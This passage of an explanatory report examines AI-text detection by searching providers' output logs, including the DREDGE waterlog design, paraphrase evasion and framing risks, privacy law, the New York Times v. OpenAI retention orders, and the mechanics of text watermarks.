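The provider could search for each paragraph separately. This would find the copied one and give teachers the marked segments that Knott and colleagues want for longer texts. But a paragraph contains less evidence than a page, and each extra search adds a chance of error. If an essay has 20 paragraphs and the search wrongly flags 1% of human-written paragraphs, about 18% of entirely human essays would have at least one paragraph flagged, assuming independent errors. To keep the share of human essays flagged at 1%, the search could wrongly flag only about one human-written paragraph in 2,000.

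Editing also mixes human and model writing. Many people write a text themselves and then ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. The log records the corrected version as the model's output, even though nearly all the words are the person's own. A later search will match both the original and the corrected version, and someone could exploit this to frame a writer. If the provider also stores the prompt, it can see that the user supplied the sentences.

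However, storing prompts can also make the problem worse. Someone could avoid a match by having the model write an essay a few sentences at a time, so that every logged response is short. Krishna and colleagues would counter this by joining each response to its prompt and searching the combined text. But the prompt often contains the user's own writing, which the search would also match. A provider that adopts this defence would need to record which words came from the user and which from the model.

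### Rewriting the text more than once

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested repeated paraphrasing with DIPPER. They stored 1,000 passages of about 300 tokens each by OPT-1.3B, a small model, and added 1,000 passages by people for comparison. After one round of paraphrasing, the search still recognised almost all the AI-generated passages. After five rounds, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to below about 60%. The repeated paraphrasing caused this drop, since the log was tiny by commercial standards and had few other entries to confuse the search.

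Krishna and colleagues had expected repeated paraphrasing to change the meaning too much to be useful, but Sadasivan and colleagues found a more moderate loss. They asked paid raters to judge DIPPER's paraphrases of text by a related model, OPT-13B. After five rounds of paraphrasing, the raters gave 61% of the passages a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, and 89% for grammar and quality. In a separate test, a question-answering program's accuracy fell from 97% on the original passages to 95.5% after five rounds. A spammer would accept that loss, while a student would have to reread the essay for errors, which takes much less effort than writing it.

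If the student asks the same chatbot to paraphrase the text, the final version is itself a logged response, and the search finds an exact match. The search also finds a match if the student uses another company's chatbot and an aggregator searches that company's log too. To avoid a match, the student needs a program that nobody logs, such as an open-weight model on a home computer.

The provider has some control over people who keep rewording a text until it passes, because the log is private and they can test each version only through the provider's own service. Like Brimhall and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues would limit the number of searches. They also suggest watching for series of similar queries and admitting only verified users, such as teachers. Limiting access to verified users conflicts with the free public checking that Knott and colleagues proposed.

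### Whether the results apply to current models

No published study seems to have tested log search on text from a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *FAID* (2025), uses similar technology to classify text rather than to search a provider's record of past responses. It describes a classifier whose performance fell by 15% to 30% on unfamiliar data, so its developers gave it a searchable collection of example texts. The software looks for examples that resemble a passage in style and meaning, which helps it classify the passage.

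In theory, better models should not make an exact copy any harder to find. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on detectors that judge a text by its own properties. Let *TV* be the total variation distance between AI-generated and human writing, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let AUROC be the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated text a higher score than a random human one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then

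AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*² / 2.

If *TV* falls to 0.2, even the best possible detector reaches only 0.68. In their survey of the field, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) apply this limit to "post-hoc" detectors such as style classifiers. They class log search and watermarking as "prepared" methods. Krishna and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't apply to a log, because the search relies on a record of what the model wrote and not on how the text reads. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, its responses would still be in the log.

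This argument is sound for copied text but weaker for paraphrases. A search that allows for rewording must distinguish a disguised copy from an independent text with similar content, and the GPT-3.5 results suggest that this can get harder as models become better informed. Paraphrasing tools have also improved since DIPPER, which is now more than three years old, and Sadasivan and colleagues expected better tools to let people evade detection with less loss of quality. The 2023 detection rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often a search would catch text disguised with a current model.

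Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter. Krishna and colleagues calculated that collecting a billion ChatGPT responses would have cost about $1 million at 2023 prices and been very slow because of rate limits. A provider that already stores its users' chats could run the experiment on its own records.

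## How outsiders could check a provider's log

A provider controls its own log, so outsiders have to trust what it reports. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company facing a lawsuit over a malicious text could use its log to prove that its model didn't write the text. The other side would have little reason to believe this, because the company could have deleted the entry before the trial. A company could also falsely claim that its model wrote a text, for example to discredit a speech that a politician wrote unaided. To protect other users, Krishna and colleagues would have a search of the log return only a yes or a no, so outsiders would have no records to inspect.

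To make such false answers detectable, Brimhall and colleagues designed the *waterlog*, a searchable log whose operator attaches a mathematical proof to every search result, including "no match". Their prototype, DREDGE, keeps a tamper-evident list of the digests and sealed details described earlier, with an index for finding similar digests.

### A list that nobody can quietly change

The list is a *transparency log*, an append-only public record whose operator can prove that an entry is in it and that nothing was removed. Engineers introduced these logs in 2013, after attackers compromised some of the authorities that issue websites' security certificates. The Go programming language now uses one to protect its software packages, and encrypted messaging services use them to let people verify each other's keys.

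A transparency log relies on a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left:

P = H(H(A), H(B)), Q = H(H(C), H(D)), R₄ = H(P, Q).

This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and R₄ is its *root*, which the operator publishes. If the operator later changed a single letter of C, then H(C), Q and the root would all change, and anyone who had saved R₄ would notice.

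An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that C is there, the operator supplies H(D) and P. A verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get Q, combines Q with P, and checks that the result matches R₄. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so in a log of a billion entries a proof needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. If the operator adds entries E and F, the new root is

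R₆ = H(R₄, S), where S = H(H(E), H(F)).

The operator supplies S, and anyone who saved R₄ can use it to recompute R₆. If the operator had secretly removed B, it could not find a value that links the old root to the new one.

### Finding a reworded text

Changing one letter in a text produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so these hashes can't find paraphrases. DREDGE therefore stores a different kind of digest called a *SimHash*, a short fingerprint that stays similar when the meaning does. The provider computes an embedding of each sentence and joins the embeddings into one long list of numbers. To get one bit of the fingerprint, software multiplies this list, number by number, by a fixed list of random numbers and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. DREDGE repeats this with 1,024 random lists to produce 1,024 bits.

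If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, the probability that their fingerprints agree on any one bit is

*p* = 1 − θ/180.

Two texts whose embeddings are 2° apart would differ in about 11 of the 1,024 bits, while texts whose embeddings are at a right angle would differ in about 512.

Comparing a fingerprint with every entry would be slow, so DREDGE indexes the entries in 478 tables. Each table uses its own selection of 31 bits from the fingerprint, rounds them to the nearest of about 67 million standard patterns using an error-correcting code, and groups entries that share a pattern. The rounding sometimes puts two slightly different fingerprints in the same group, but often it doesn't, so DREDGE uses many tables to give them more chances to match.

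To search for a doubtful text, software works out which drawer of each cabinet the text would go in, then looks in those drawers. In the tests, an entry counted as a match if it was in at least 304 of the 478 drawers. By the formula above, this strict threshold corresponds to agreement on roughly 98% of the bits, or an angle of about 3°.

The operator also keeps the index in a Merkle tree, where a drawer's label determines its position. This lets the operator prove what a drawer contains, or that it is empty. An auditor can pick any entry in the log, work out which drawer it belongs in and demand proof that it is there. These checks make a "no match" result credible because an auditor can detect when the operator has left a logged entry out of the index.

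Unrelated texts sometimes share a drawer by chance. Brimhall and colleagues calculate that at about 8 million responses a day, a search would return about 60 chance candidates for each day of the log, or 21,900 for a year. The software can discard those that appear in too few drawers. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day, the same formula gives almost 18,000 candidates for each day. The formula assumes that fingerprints are evenly spread, but real conversations cluster around popular subjects. In the worst case, if all the fingerprints were identical, every search would return the entire log.

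### One letter, from the chatbot to the investigator

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a fake resignation letter from a town's mayor. The provider's model writes the letter, and the provider computes its SimHash. The provider also combines the prompt and the user's identity with a random number and hashes the result:

commitment = H(prompt and user, random number).

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't read the details from the hash, and they can't test guesses at the name because they don't know the random number. The provider can later open the envelope by revealing the details and the random number, but it can't substitute a different name without finding a second input with the same hash.

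The provider sends the SimHash and the commitment to the log's operator, which can be a separate organisation. The operator adds the entry, updates the index and returns an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. If the proofs are valid, the provider passes them to the user along with the letter. The user's software checks them too, and broadcasts a complaint if they fail.

The user changes some of the words and posts the letter online. An investigator computes the SimHash of the posted version, looks in the matching drawers and finds the entry. The operator's proofs show that the entry is in the log and that the investigator has seen the full contents of those drawers. The investigator has good evidence that a participating provider's model wrote the letter, and asks that provider to open the commitment. Even if the provider refuses, it can't remove the entry from the log.

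Brimhall and colleagues also suggest a compromise for a provider that doesn't want to name the user. The provider could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that the user is not among a given list of people. This could clear a suspect without identifying the user. DREDGE doesn't include this feature yet.

### How many edited texts it caught

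Brimhall and colleagues compared DREDGE with a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, which makes the model more likely to use a secretly chosen set of words. They tested both methods on texts in which GPT-2 and OPT-13B continued Wikipedia passages and answered questions from a Reddit forum. They then edited the texts by replacing half the words with synonyms using GPT-4o, misspelling half the words, or paraphrasing the whole text with DIPPER. The table gives the share of texts that each method still detected at a 1% false positive rate.

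| Edit | Method | GPT-2, Wikipedia-style | GPT-2, answers | OPT-13B, Wikipedia-style | OPT-13B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Log | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | Watermark | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Synonyms | Log | 96.2% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| Synonyms | Watermark | 95.9% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Misspellings | Log | 94.8% | 98.5% | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Misspellings | Watermark | 89.7% | 77.5% | 70.0% | 54.6% |
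| Paraphrase | Log | 93.4% | 97.2% | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| Paraphrase | Watermark | 68.9% | 71.2% | 63.7% | 65.5% |

The log did better on every kind of edited text. Its lead was largest and steadiest for paraphrases, at 22 to 26 percentage points, as one would expect from a fingerprint of meaning. For synonyms in GPT-2's Wikipedia-style text, the two methods were practically equal. GPT-4o also didn't replace every word the team had marked, which made the synonym test milder.

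When the team instead removed the beginning of each text, both methods worked well until about half the text was gone. After that, the log's detection rate fell well below the watermark's, because the remaining fragment no longer had the same overall meaning as the logged response. Someone who copies two paragraphs from a long answer could therefore avoid detection by the log more easily than by the watermark.

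The extra proofs may have made the search somewhat less accurate than an ordinary one. Krishna and colleagues tested the same two models on the same kind of questions, with DIPPER set to change words without reordering the content. Their watermark results, 71.1% and 65.5%, are almost identical to those in the table, so the two test setups were probably the same. Plain word matching in a log of 3,000 responses found 99.2% of the GPT-2 paraphrases and 99.3% of the OPT-13B ones, while DREDGE found 97.2% and 87.7%. Brimhall and colleagues don't give the size of their test log, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a private log can be at least as accurate as a waterlog, so the reason to choose a waterlog is that outsiders can check it.

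*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it, while a provider's log covers only requests to its own service. Anyone with access to the detector can test the text directly. The detection rates above don't measure this practical advantage. A waterlog reduces it, because outsiders can search the log and several providers can share it, but somebody still has to keep it running for as long as people want to check old texts.

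### What the proofs cost in time

Computing a SimHash took less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop. Adding an entry to the log took about 1 to 1.4 seconds, and filing it in the index took roughly another 6 to 18 seconds. Brimhall and colleagues say detection takes a few seconds, but their chart of lookup times extends to 140 seconds.

Almost all of this delay comes from the software that makes the index verifiable. With an ordinary index in memory, which produces no proofs, filing and lookup each took less than a tenth of a second. The team used an old version of Trillian, Google's transparency-log software, whose verifiable index slows down as the number of drawers grows. Later versions dropped this index. Brimhall and colleagues expect that techniques from encrypted messaging, where companies maintain similar structures for users' keys, could make DREDGE much faster.

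At 2.5 billion replies a day, a provider would add about 29,000 entries a second. Each entry goes in 478 drawers, so the index would need nearly 14 million updates a second. If each drawer stores an eight-byte pointer to the entry, the pointers for one reply take 3.8 kilobytes, more than the 2.5 kilobytes of a typical 500-token reply.

### Putting a human text in the log

*Framing* means making it look as if the model wrote a text that it did not write. Someone who asks a chatbot to repeat or paraphrase a person's essay creates a log entry that resembles the essay, and a later search for the essay will find that entry. When Sadasivan and colleagues tried this against the log search of Krishna and colleagues, it worked every time, even though the log was private. They give the example of a teacher who wants to accuse an innocent student of cheating.

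Song and Shahabi propose excluding passages that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. This rule would stop someone from planting an exact copy of an essay in the log, but it probably wouldn't stop a paraphrase. The model can reword an essay in many ways, so no single version is very likely, and the rule would accept the one it produces. A search by meaning would then match that version to the original.

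Brimhall and colleagues rely on dates instead. Suppose a politician gives a televised speech on Monday, when the log has 5 million entries. On Tuesday, someone feeds the speech to a chatbot to make it look AI-written, creating entry number 5,200,000. Anyone who saved Monday's root can verify that the log was smaller then, so the entry must have come after the speech. To frame the politician, the attacker would have had to predict the speech and get a model to write it beforehand. The log would also hold a commitment to the attacker's identity.

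The team conjectures, but has not proved, that a text is hard to predict when its author had a lot of freedom in wording it. Their formal proof of "unframeability" covers a narrower case, in which someone tries to change the prompt or user linked to an existing entry.

An investigator should search the log only as it stood when the text first appeared. Song and Shahabi describe a similar requirement, which they call *anytime soundness*: if a text doesn't match the record when someone writes it, it should have only a negligible probability of matching later. A log that matches paraphrases can't meet this requirement without dates, because anyone can later add a paraphrase of an existing text.

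The defence fails if the writer can't prove when the original existed. Unlike a televised speech, an unpublished manuscript usually has no public date. A co-author, reviewer or roommate who sees a draft can give it to a chatbot weeks before it is published, and the log will contain a correctly dated entry older than the publication. A student is safer if the school's system recorded the time of submission and the accuser saw the essay only afterwards. But if the student had shown the teacher an early draft, the log entry could predate the submission.

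Opening the commitment could help in these cases, because it would show that the prompt contained the whole draft and might show that the account belonged to the accuser. But the provider would have to cooperate, and the accuser may have used a false name. A writer who asked the chatbot to correct the grammar would also have pasted in the whole draft, so the prompt may not be conclusive. A match in the log is therefore weak evidence against the author of an unpublished text until someone has seen the prompt and knows who sent it.

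### What the design takes for granted

Brimhall and colleagues assume that the provider follows the procedure when it generates a text and does not collude with the user. If the two agree not to log a text, there is no entry to find. The team notes that watermarks depend on the same assumption, since a provider can also agree to leave out the mark.

But the provider may not need an agreement, because the design relies on users to complain when an entry is missing, and a user who plans to pass off the text as their own has no reason to complain. A waterlog is therefore much better at stopping a provider from deleting an entry than at making sure the provider adds it. Auditors could check for missing entries by requesting texts through ordinary accounts and looking for them in the log.

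The provider also must not know the random numbers behind SimHash before it trains its model. Otherwise it could train the model to write texts that all have the same fingerprint, or texts that the index fails to find. Strictly applied, this rule requires new random numbers for each new model, so a search across several models would need a separate fingerprint for each set. Brimhall and colleagues think that generating the numbers jointly with cryptographic techniques could remove this restriction, but they leave that to future work.

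The design also assumes a limit on how often anyone can query the log, but this may give less protection than the team hopes. In DREDGE, investigators compute the SimHash themselves, so they have the random numbers. A user who obtains those numbers can compare the fingerprint of the chatbot's original answer with that of each reworded version without querying the log, a weakness that a private log doesn't have.

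Finally, everyone has to see the same log. In a *split-view attack*, a dishonest operator keeps two versions, each with valid proofs, and shows investigators the one that is missing an entry. People can detect this by comparing the roots the operator has given them, which is called gossiping. Brimhall and colleagues recommend gossiping but don't specify how users, newspapers and courts would do it.

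### Records that both sides sign

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, argue that public transparency logs are poorly suited to private conversations because users delete chats, edit old prompts and ask for new answers, while an append-only log assumes a single sequence that nobody revises. They are mainly concerned with chat records used in court. In the American case *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the plaintiffs submitted complete chat records as evidence that the product was defective. Courts currently have to accept such records based on seized devices, admissions or the assumption that the platform has not altered its files.

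In one system, the user's device and the provider's server both sign a Merkle root that covers all the conversations in the account. If either side later changes a conversation, the other can show that it did. When the user deletes a chat, the system replaces it with a marker that still commits to the earlier state. The user's devices compare signed roots to catch a server that shows them different histories. In a prototype, the signatures and hashes added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text, and the main operations took at most a few milliseconds.

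This takes far less work than DREDGE because it doesn't search for anything. An investigator with an anonymous letter can't use it because they don't know whose account to look in. A student who admits to using a chatbot could use it to show a teacher exactly what they asked for and what they got back, though it couldn't show that the student had no other account.

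## Privacy, retention and access to the records

A complete output log would hold far more than essays and news articles. People ask chatbots whether a lump is dangerous or how to leave a violent partner. Lawyers draft settlement offers with them, and engineers paste in code for unreleased products. A provider that logged every output to catch some dishonest texts would store all of this, and a leak, a curious employee or a court order could expose it.

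To reduce the risk, the EU's Code of Practice limits any logging to the model's output, as Bontcheva and colleagues specify. This only partly protects users, because answers often repeat the question. An answer that begins "Since your biopsy showed lymphoma and you haven't told your employer" reveals most of the prompt. Proofreading and translation, which Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists among common uses of its models, reveal even more. If a user asks for a corrected version of a confidential contract, the logged output will contain the whole corrected contract.

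### Why fingerprints still leak

If a provider deletes the text and keeps only embeddings, which people can't read, software can often still recover the words. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes an attack by someone who has obtained an embedding and can run the encoder that produced it. A language model trained for the task guesses the text. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, and the model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. Repeating this step recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. The attack also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

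Thirty-two tokens is about one long sentence, and DREDGE embeds text one sentence at a time. But it stores only a fingerprint of the embeddings, which contains much less detail than the embeddings themselves, so word-for-word recovery should be harder.

But even a coarse fingerprint lets someone test a guess about what a text said. Suppose a manager suspects that an employee has asked a chatbot to draft a harassment complaint. The manager writes a plausible complaint, computes its fingerprint and looks for a match. Because the search tolerates rewording, the guess only has to be close. A close guess would not match in a log of exact cryptographic hashes, but the manager could still put each of 500 employees' names into a standard letter and test all 500 versions.

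Any fingerprint that can recognise a reworded text reveals some of the text's meaning to anyone who has the fingerprint. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings blocked most reconstruction of the text and barely harmed ordinary search. A log with hundreds of billions of entries can tolerate less noise, because it has to distinguish texts that are already very similar. The provider could also compute fingerprints with a secret key, so that someone who stole the log couldn't test guesses about its contents, but outsiders would then have to send their texts to the provider to check them.

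### What providers keep now

For many consumers, much of the log already exists. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Conversations the user doesn't delete can stay for years. OpenAI also clears logs after 30 days for its API, which businesses use to build products on its models. Organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise set their own retention period. Some API customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

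Compulsory logging would break these agreements and replace the 30-day limits with much longer ones. One provider has already started keeping more data for security reasons. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several requests, and expected the policy to be unpopular.

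OpenAI was testing an alternative that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The customer either keeps the data or holds the encryption keys while OpenAI stores it. An output log could work similarly, with each business keeping its own record and disclosing only whether a passage matches it. But a company suspected of publishing fake reviews would then control the evidence against it.

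A log that covered only the last 30 days would be enough for a teacher checking a recent essay, but an editor could not use it to check a novel finished last year.

### The order to keep everything

The closest real example of compulsory retention comes from a copyright dispute. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations later joined it. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of how it used their journalism. In January 2025 they complained to a federal court in New York that OpenAI was deleting some of these records. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the records, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for these deletions and had a right to them under privacy laws around the world.

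After the news organisations renewed their request, Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it, and it covered temporary chats and API responses (LexBlog, *Too Big to Preserve*, 2025). It didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. On 27 May the court clarified that ChatGPT Enterprise was also exempt.

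On 16 May, Wang denied a first request to reconsider. OpenAI then filed a formal objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) on 3 June, arguing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified such a broad demand. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein considered it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

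A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has a motive to delete the chat. If an output log erases its record whenever a user deletes a chat, it will lose many of the records that matter most.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. On 9 October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York set out the parties' agreed terms in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, many of them news sites. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

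The plaintiffs also sought the logs that OpenAI routinely kept. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a further order required the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and OpenAI resisted it on privacy grounds. Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it contained none of the chats that the 2025 order had saved from deletion. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*. These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

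De-identification removes names and account details, but a mention of an unusual illness in a small town can still identify a patient. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected so much data. The case supports this criticism. Users had these conversations for their own reasons, and the records became evidence in someone else's lawsuit because they existed. A log built for detection would be larger, and police, divorce lawyers and foreign governments would probably request access to it.

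The dispute is also about what OpenAI can already search. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise the company, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could find their content in ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A lawyer for several of the newspapers told the Associated Press that OpenAI had for two years misrepresented its ability to search its logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If the accusation is correct, OpenAI already has some of the software that a public log search would need.

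### Purpose and time limits in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers stored text about any identifiable person. Its *purpose limitation* rule allows a company to collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and forbids reusing the data in ways incompatible with them. Its *storage limitation* rule allows the company to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require.

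Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash shares health information to get an answer. Letting strangers compare texts with that answer uses the information for a different purpose. The provider could announce this use in advance, but would also need a legal basis for it. A statute like the one Knott and colleagues proposed could provide that basis, although the GDPR requires such a law to be proportionate to its aim and sets stricter conditions for health data. The announcement also wouldn't reach the colleagues, patients and former partners whom users write about.

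Storage limitation is the harder rule to satisfy because a text can resurface decades after a model wrote it, so a provider could always argue that it still needs the record. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a comparable scheme, a directive that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's calls and emails for six months to two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. A compulsory output log would store the content itself, and would do so to catch plagiarised essays as well as serious crimes. Its defenders could reply that a search returning only "yes" or "no" reveals far less than giving police the records. That might justify a short retention period, but it is hard to see how it could justify an unlimited one.

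The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, which an append-only log makes difficult. In DREDGE, a provider could destroy the prompt, the user's identity and the random number behind a sealed commitment. Nobody could ever open the commitment after that, but the fingerprint would remain in the log.

The Code of Practice (Bontcheva and colleagues) contains a stricter version of these principles. Signatories that choose to log must give users control over what is logged and for how long, delete the logs once they have served their purpose, and respect the protection of journalists' sources. The Code also rules out reading these terms as a general commitment to store prompts. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) reports a warning from the human rights group WITNESS that signed metadata may expose sources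 too.

Voluntary, short-lived logs are the easiest to defend under European law, but dishonest users can avoid them more easily than any other kind. A student who plans to cheat can switch logging off before asking for an essay.

### What open access would allow

Readers would benefit most from a detector that anyone could use. Aaronson, who worked on OpenAI's early watermark, told EUobserver he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). But an open detector also lets someone who is cheating check whether a text gets flagged before submitting it.

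The figures for OpenAI's text watermark show how much this could help. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for several versions of a passage and tests each one. If the detector catches each version with probability *d*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* versions passes is

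1 − *d*^*k*.

With ten versions, that is 89% for 200 tokens and 40% for 400 tokens, without the student editing any text. Someone willing to edit could do better if the detector returned a numerical score, because the score would show which changes helped.

This trick doesn't work against a log, which contains all ten versions.

A log creates a privacy problem that a watermark detector doesn't. The detector needs only the key and the submitted text, so its result discloses nothing about anyone else's conversations, whereas a match in a log shows that somebody received a similar text from the model. If anyone could search the log, a manager could find a harassment complaint with a few searches, without obtaining any fingerprints.

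The people who submit texts need protection as well, because they may be checking an unpublished manuscript or a patient's letter. The Code requires providers to delete the submitted text immediately after the check. It also encourages them to accept, where possible, a derivative that doesn't reveal the text's meaning. An exact hash might qualify, but it wouldn't work with a log that is searched by meaning.

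### Who may use the detectors

The largest providers currently restrict access to their text detectors. The Code permits this while text watermarks remain unreliable, but signatories must give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. Detectors for images, audio and video are open to the public by default. Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog that this makes detectors most accessible for the media in which determined deceivers have the most to gain.

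OpenAI began taking applications from researchers and expert organisations to use its text watermark detector on 5 October 2026, and decides on them case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. Rijo reports that the company is keeping it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anyone can use OpenAI's image and audio checker, which the company described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

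Stan (2026) noted in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Anthropic had not released a detector by mid-August. Anthropic now offers one in private preview to the kinds of organisation that the Code lists, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Others can register their interest, and the company plans to widen access over time.

Google added its SynthID watermark to Gemini's text in 2024 and released the tool as open source, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Outsiders can use the software to mark and check text with their own keys, but they can't check Gemini's text without Google's key. In May 2025 Google announced a separate portal, SynthID Detector, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

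All three companies test for watermarks, but none has announced a public search of its stored answers. They give access to the tests mostly to organisations that investigate writers, so a freelance author or a student accused of using AI would usually have to ask one of those organisations to run the test. The Code helps a little by requiring signatories to provide a digitally signed result on request, with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted text. An accused student could compute the essay's hash and confirm that the school had tested the right version.

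From 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). One permitted solution is a shared detector, which would be similar to the aggregator Knott and colleagues wanted. A shared detector could apply one set of query limits, so that a cheat couldn't get more queries by switching between services.

### Limits on queries

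Rate limits make trial and error less effective. If the student above could test only two versions of the 200-token passage, the chance of finding one that passes would fall from 89% to 36%. But people can open several accounts, and the Code guarantees unlimited free checks for media, researchers, schools and other listed groups. For those users, a provider has to rely on the identity checks and monitoring that Krishna and colleagues suggested.

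Yes-or-no answers hide the user, the prompt and the date, and give an attacker less guidance than a score would. They also give an accused writer very little evidence for a defence, because a "yes" doesn't show which paragraph matched or whether the writer had only asked for a grammar check. A provider could release those details to a court or an appeals panel and withhold them from ordinary users. In a log search, though, even a "yes" may expose a secret, because it confirms that the log contains a matching text.

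A minimum query length helps prevent people from probing the records by guessing their text. Krishna and colleagues' search became much more reliable at about 50 tokens, and a stranger would struggle to guess that much of someone's personal letter closely enough to match it. Standard documents, such as a dismissal letter where only the name and date vary, are easier to guess, so even a 200-token minimum would offer them little protection unless the search ignored the standard wording.

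Deleting records on a schedule limits what a thief can steal and what a court can demand. But if a provider deletes records after 30 days, a later search that returns "no match" may show only that the record is gone. The provider should state which dates the search covered with every result. A watermark can still be checked after the records are deleted, as long as somebody keeps the key and a working detector.

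## How a text watermark is written and detected

A watermark detector needs no stored text because the provider builds the evidence into the random draws that choose each token. These draws normally use random numbers that nobody keeps. To watermark a text, the software instead computes the numbers by feeding a key and the last few tokens, called the *window*, into a hash function. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them from the same window. The detector recomputes them at each position in a finished text and tests whether the tokens fit them better than chance would explain.

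Google seems to have used an early watermark of this kind in 2011 to keep Google Translate's output out of its own training data, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). Two schemes for large language models followed soon after ChatGPT's release, and providers' current watermarks build on them.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, first describe a strict watermark. Before each token, software hashes the preceding token and uses the hash to split the vocabulary at random into equal green and red lists. The model may choose only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists picks a green token about half the time, so 16 green tokens in a row are strong evidence that the text is watermarked. But the rule also blocks words that the text needs. After "Barack", for example,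 "Obama" has an even chance of being on the red list.

Their practical version favours green tokens without banning red ones. A model first gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The software adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token. If *g* is the total probability of all green tokens before the bonus, a green token's probability *p* becomes

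*p* × e^δ / (1 − *g* + *g* × e^δ),

and a red token's becomes

*p* / (1 − *g* + *g* × e^δ).

In the earlier example, "The committee postponed its", the model gave "decision" 46%, "meeting" 31% and "vote" 14%. If "meeting" and "vote" are green, "decision" is red, and the remaining 9% is split evenly between green and red tokens, then a bonus of δ = 2 raises "meeting" to 55% and lowers "decision" to 11%. The bonus has much less effect when one word is nearly certain. A red token that starts at 99.9% stays at 99.3% or higher.

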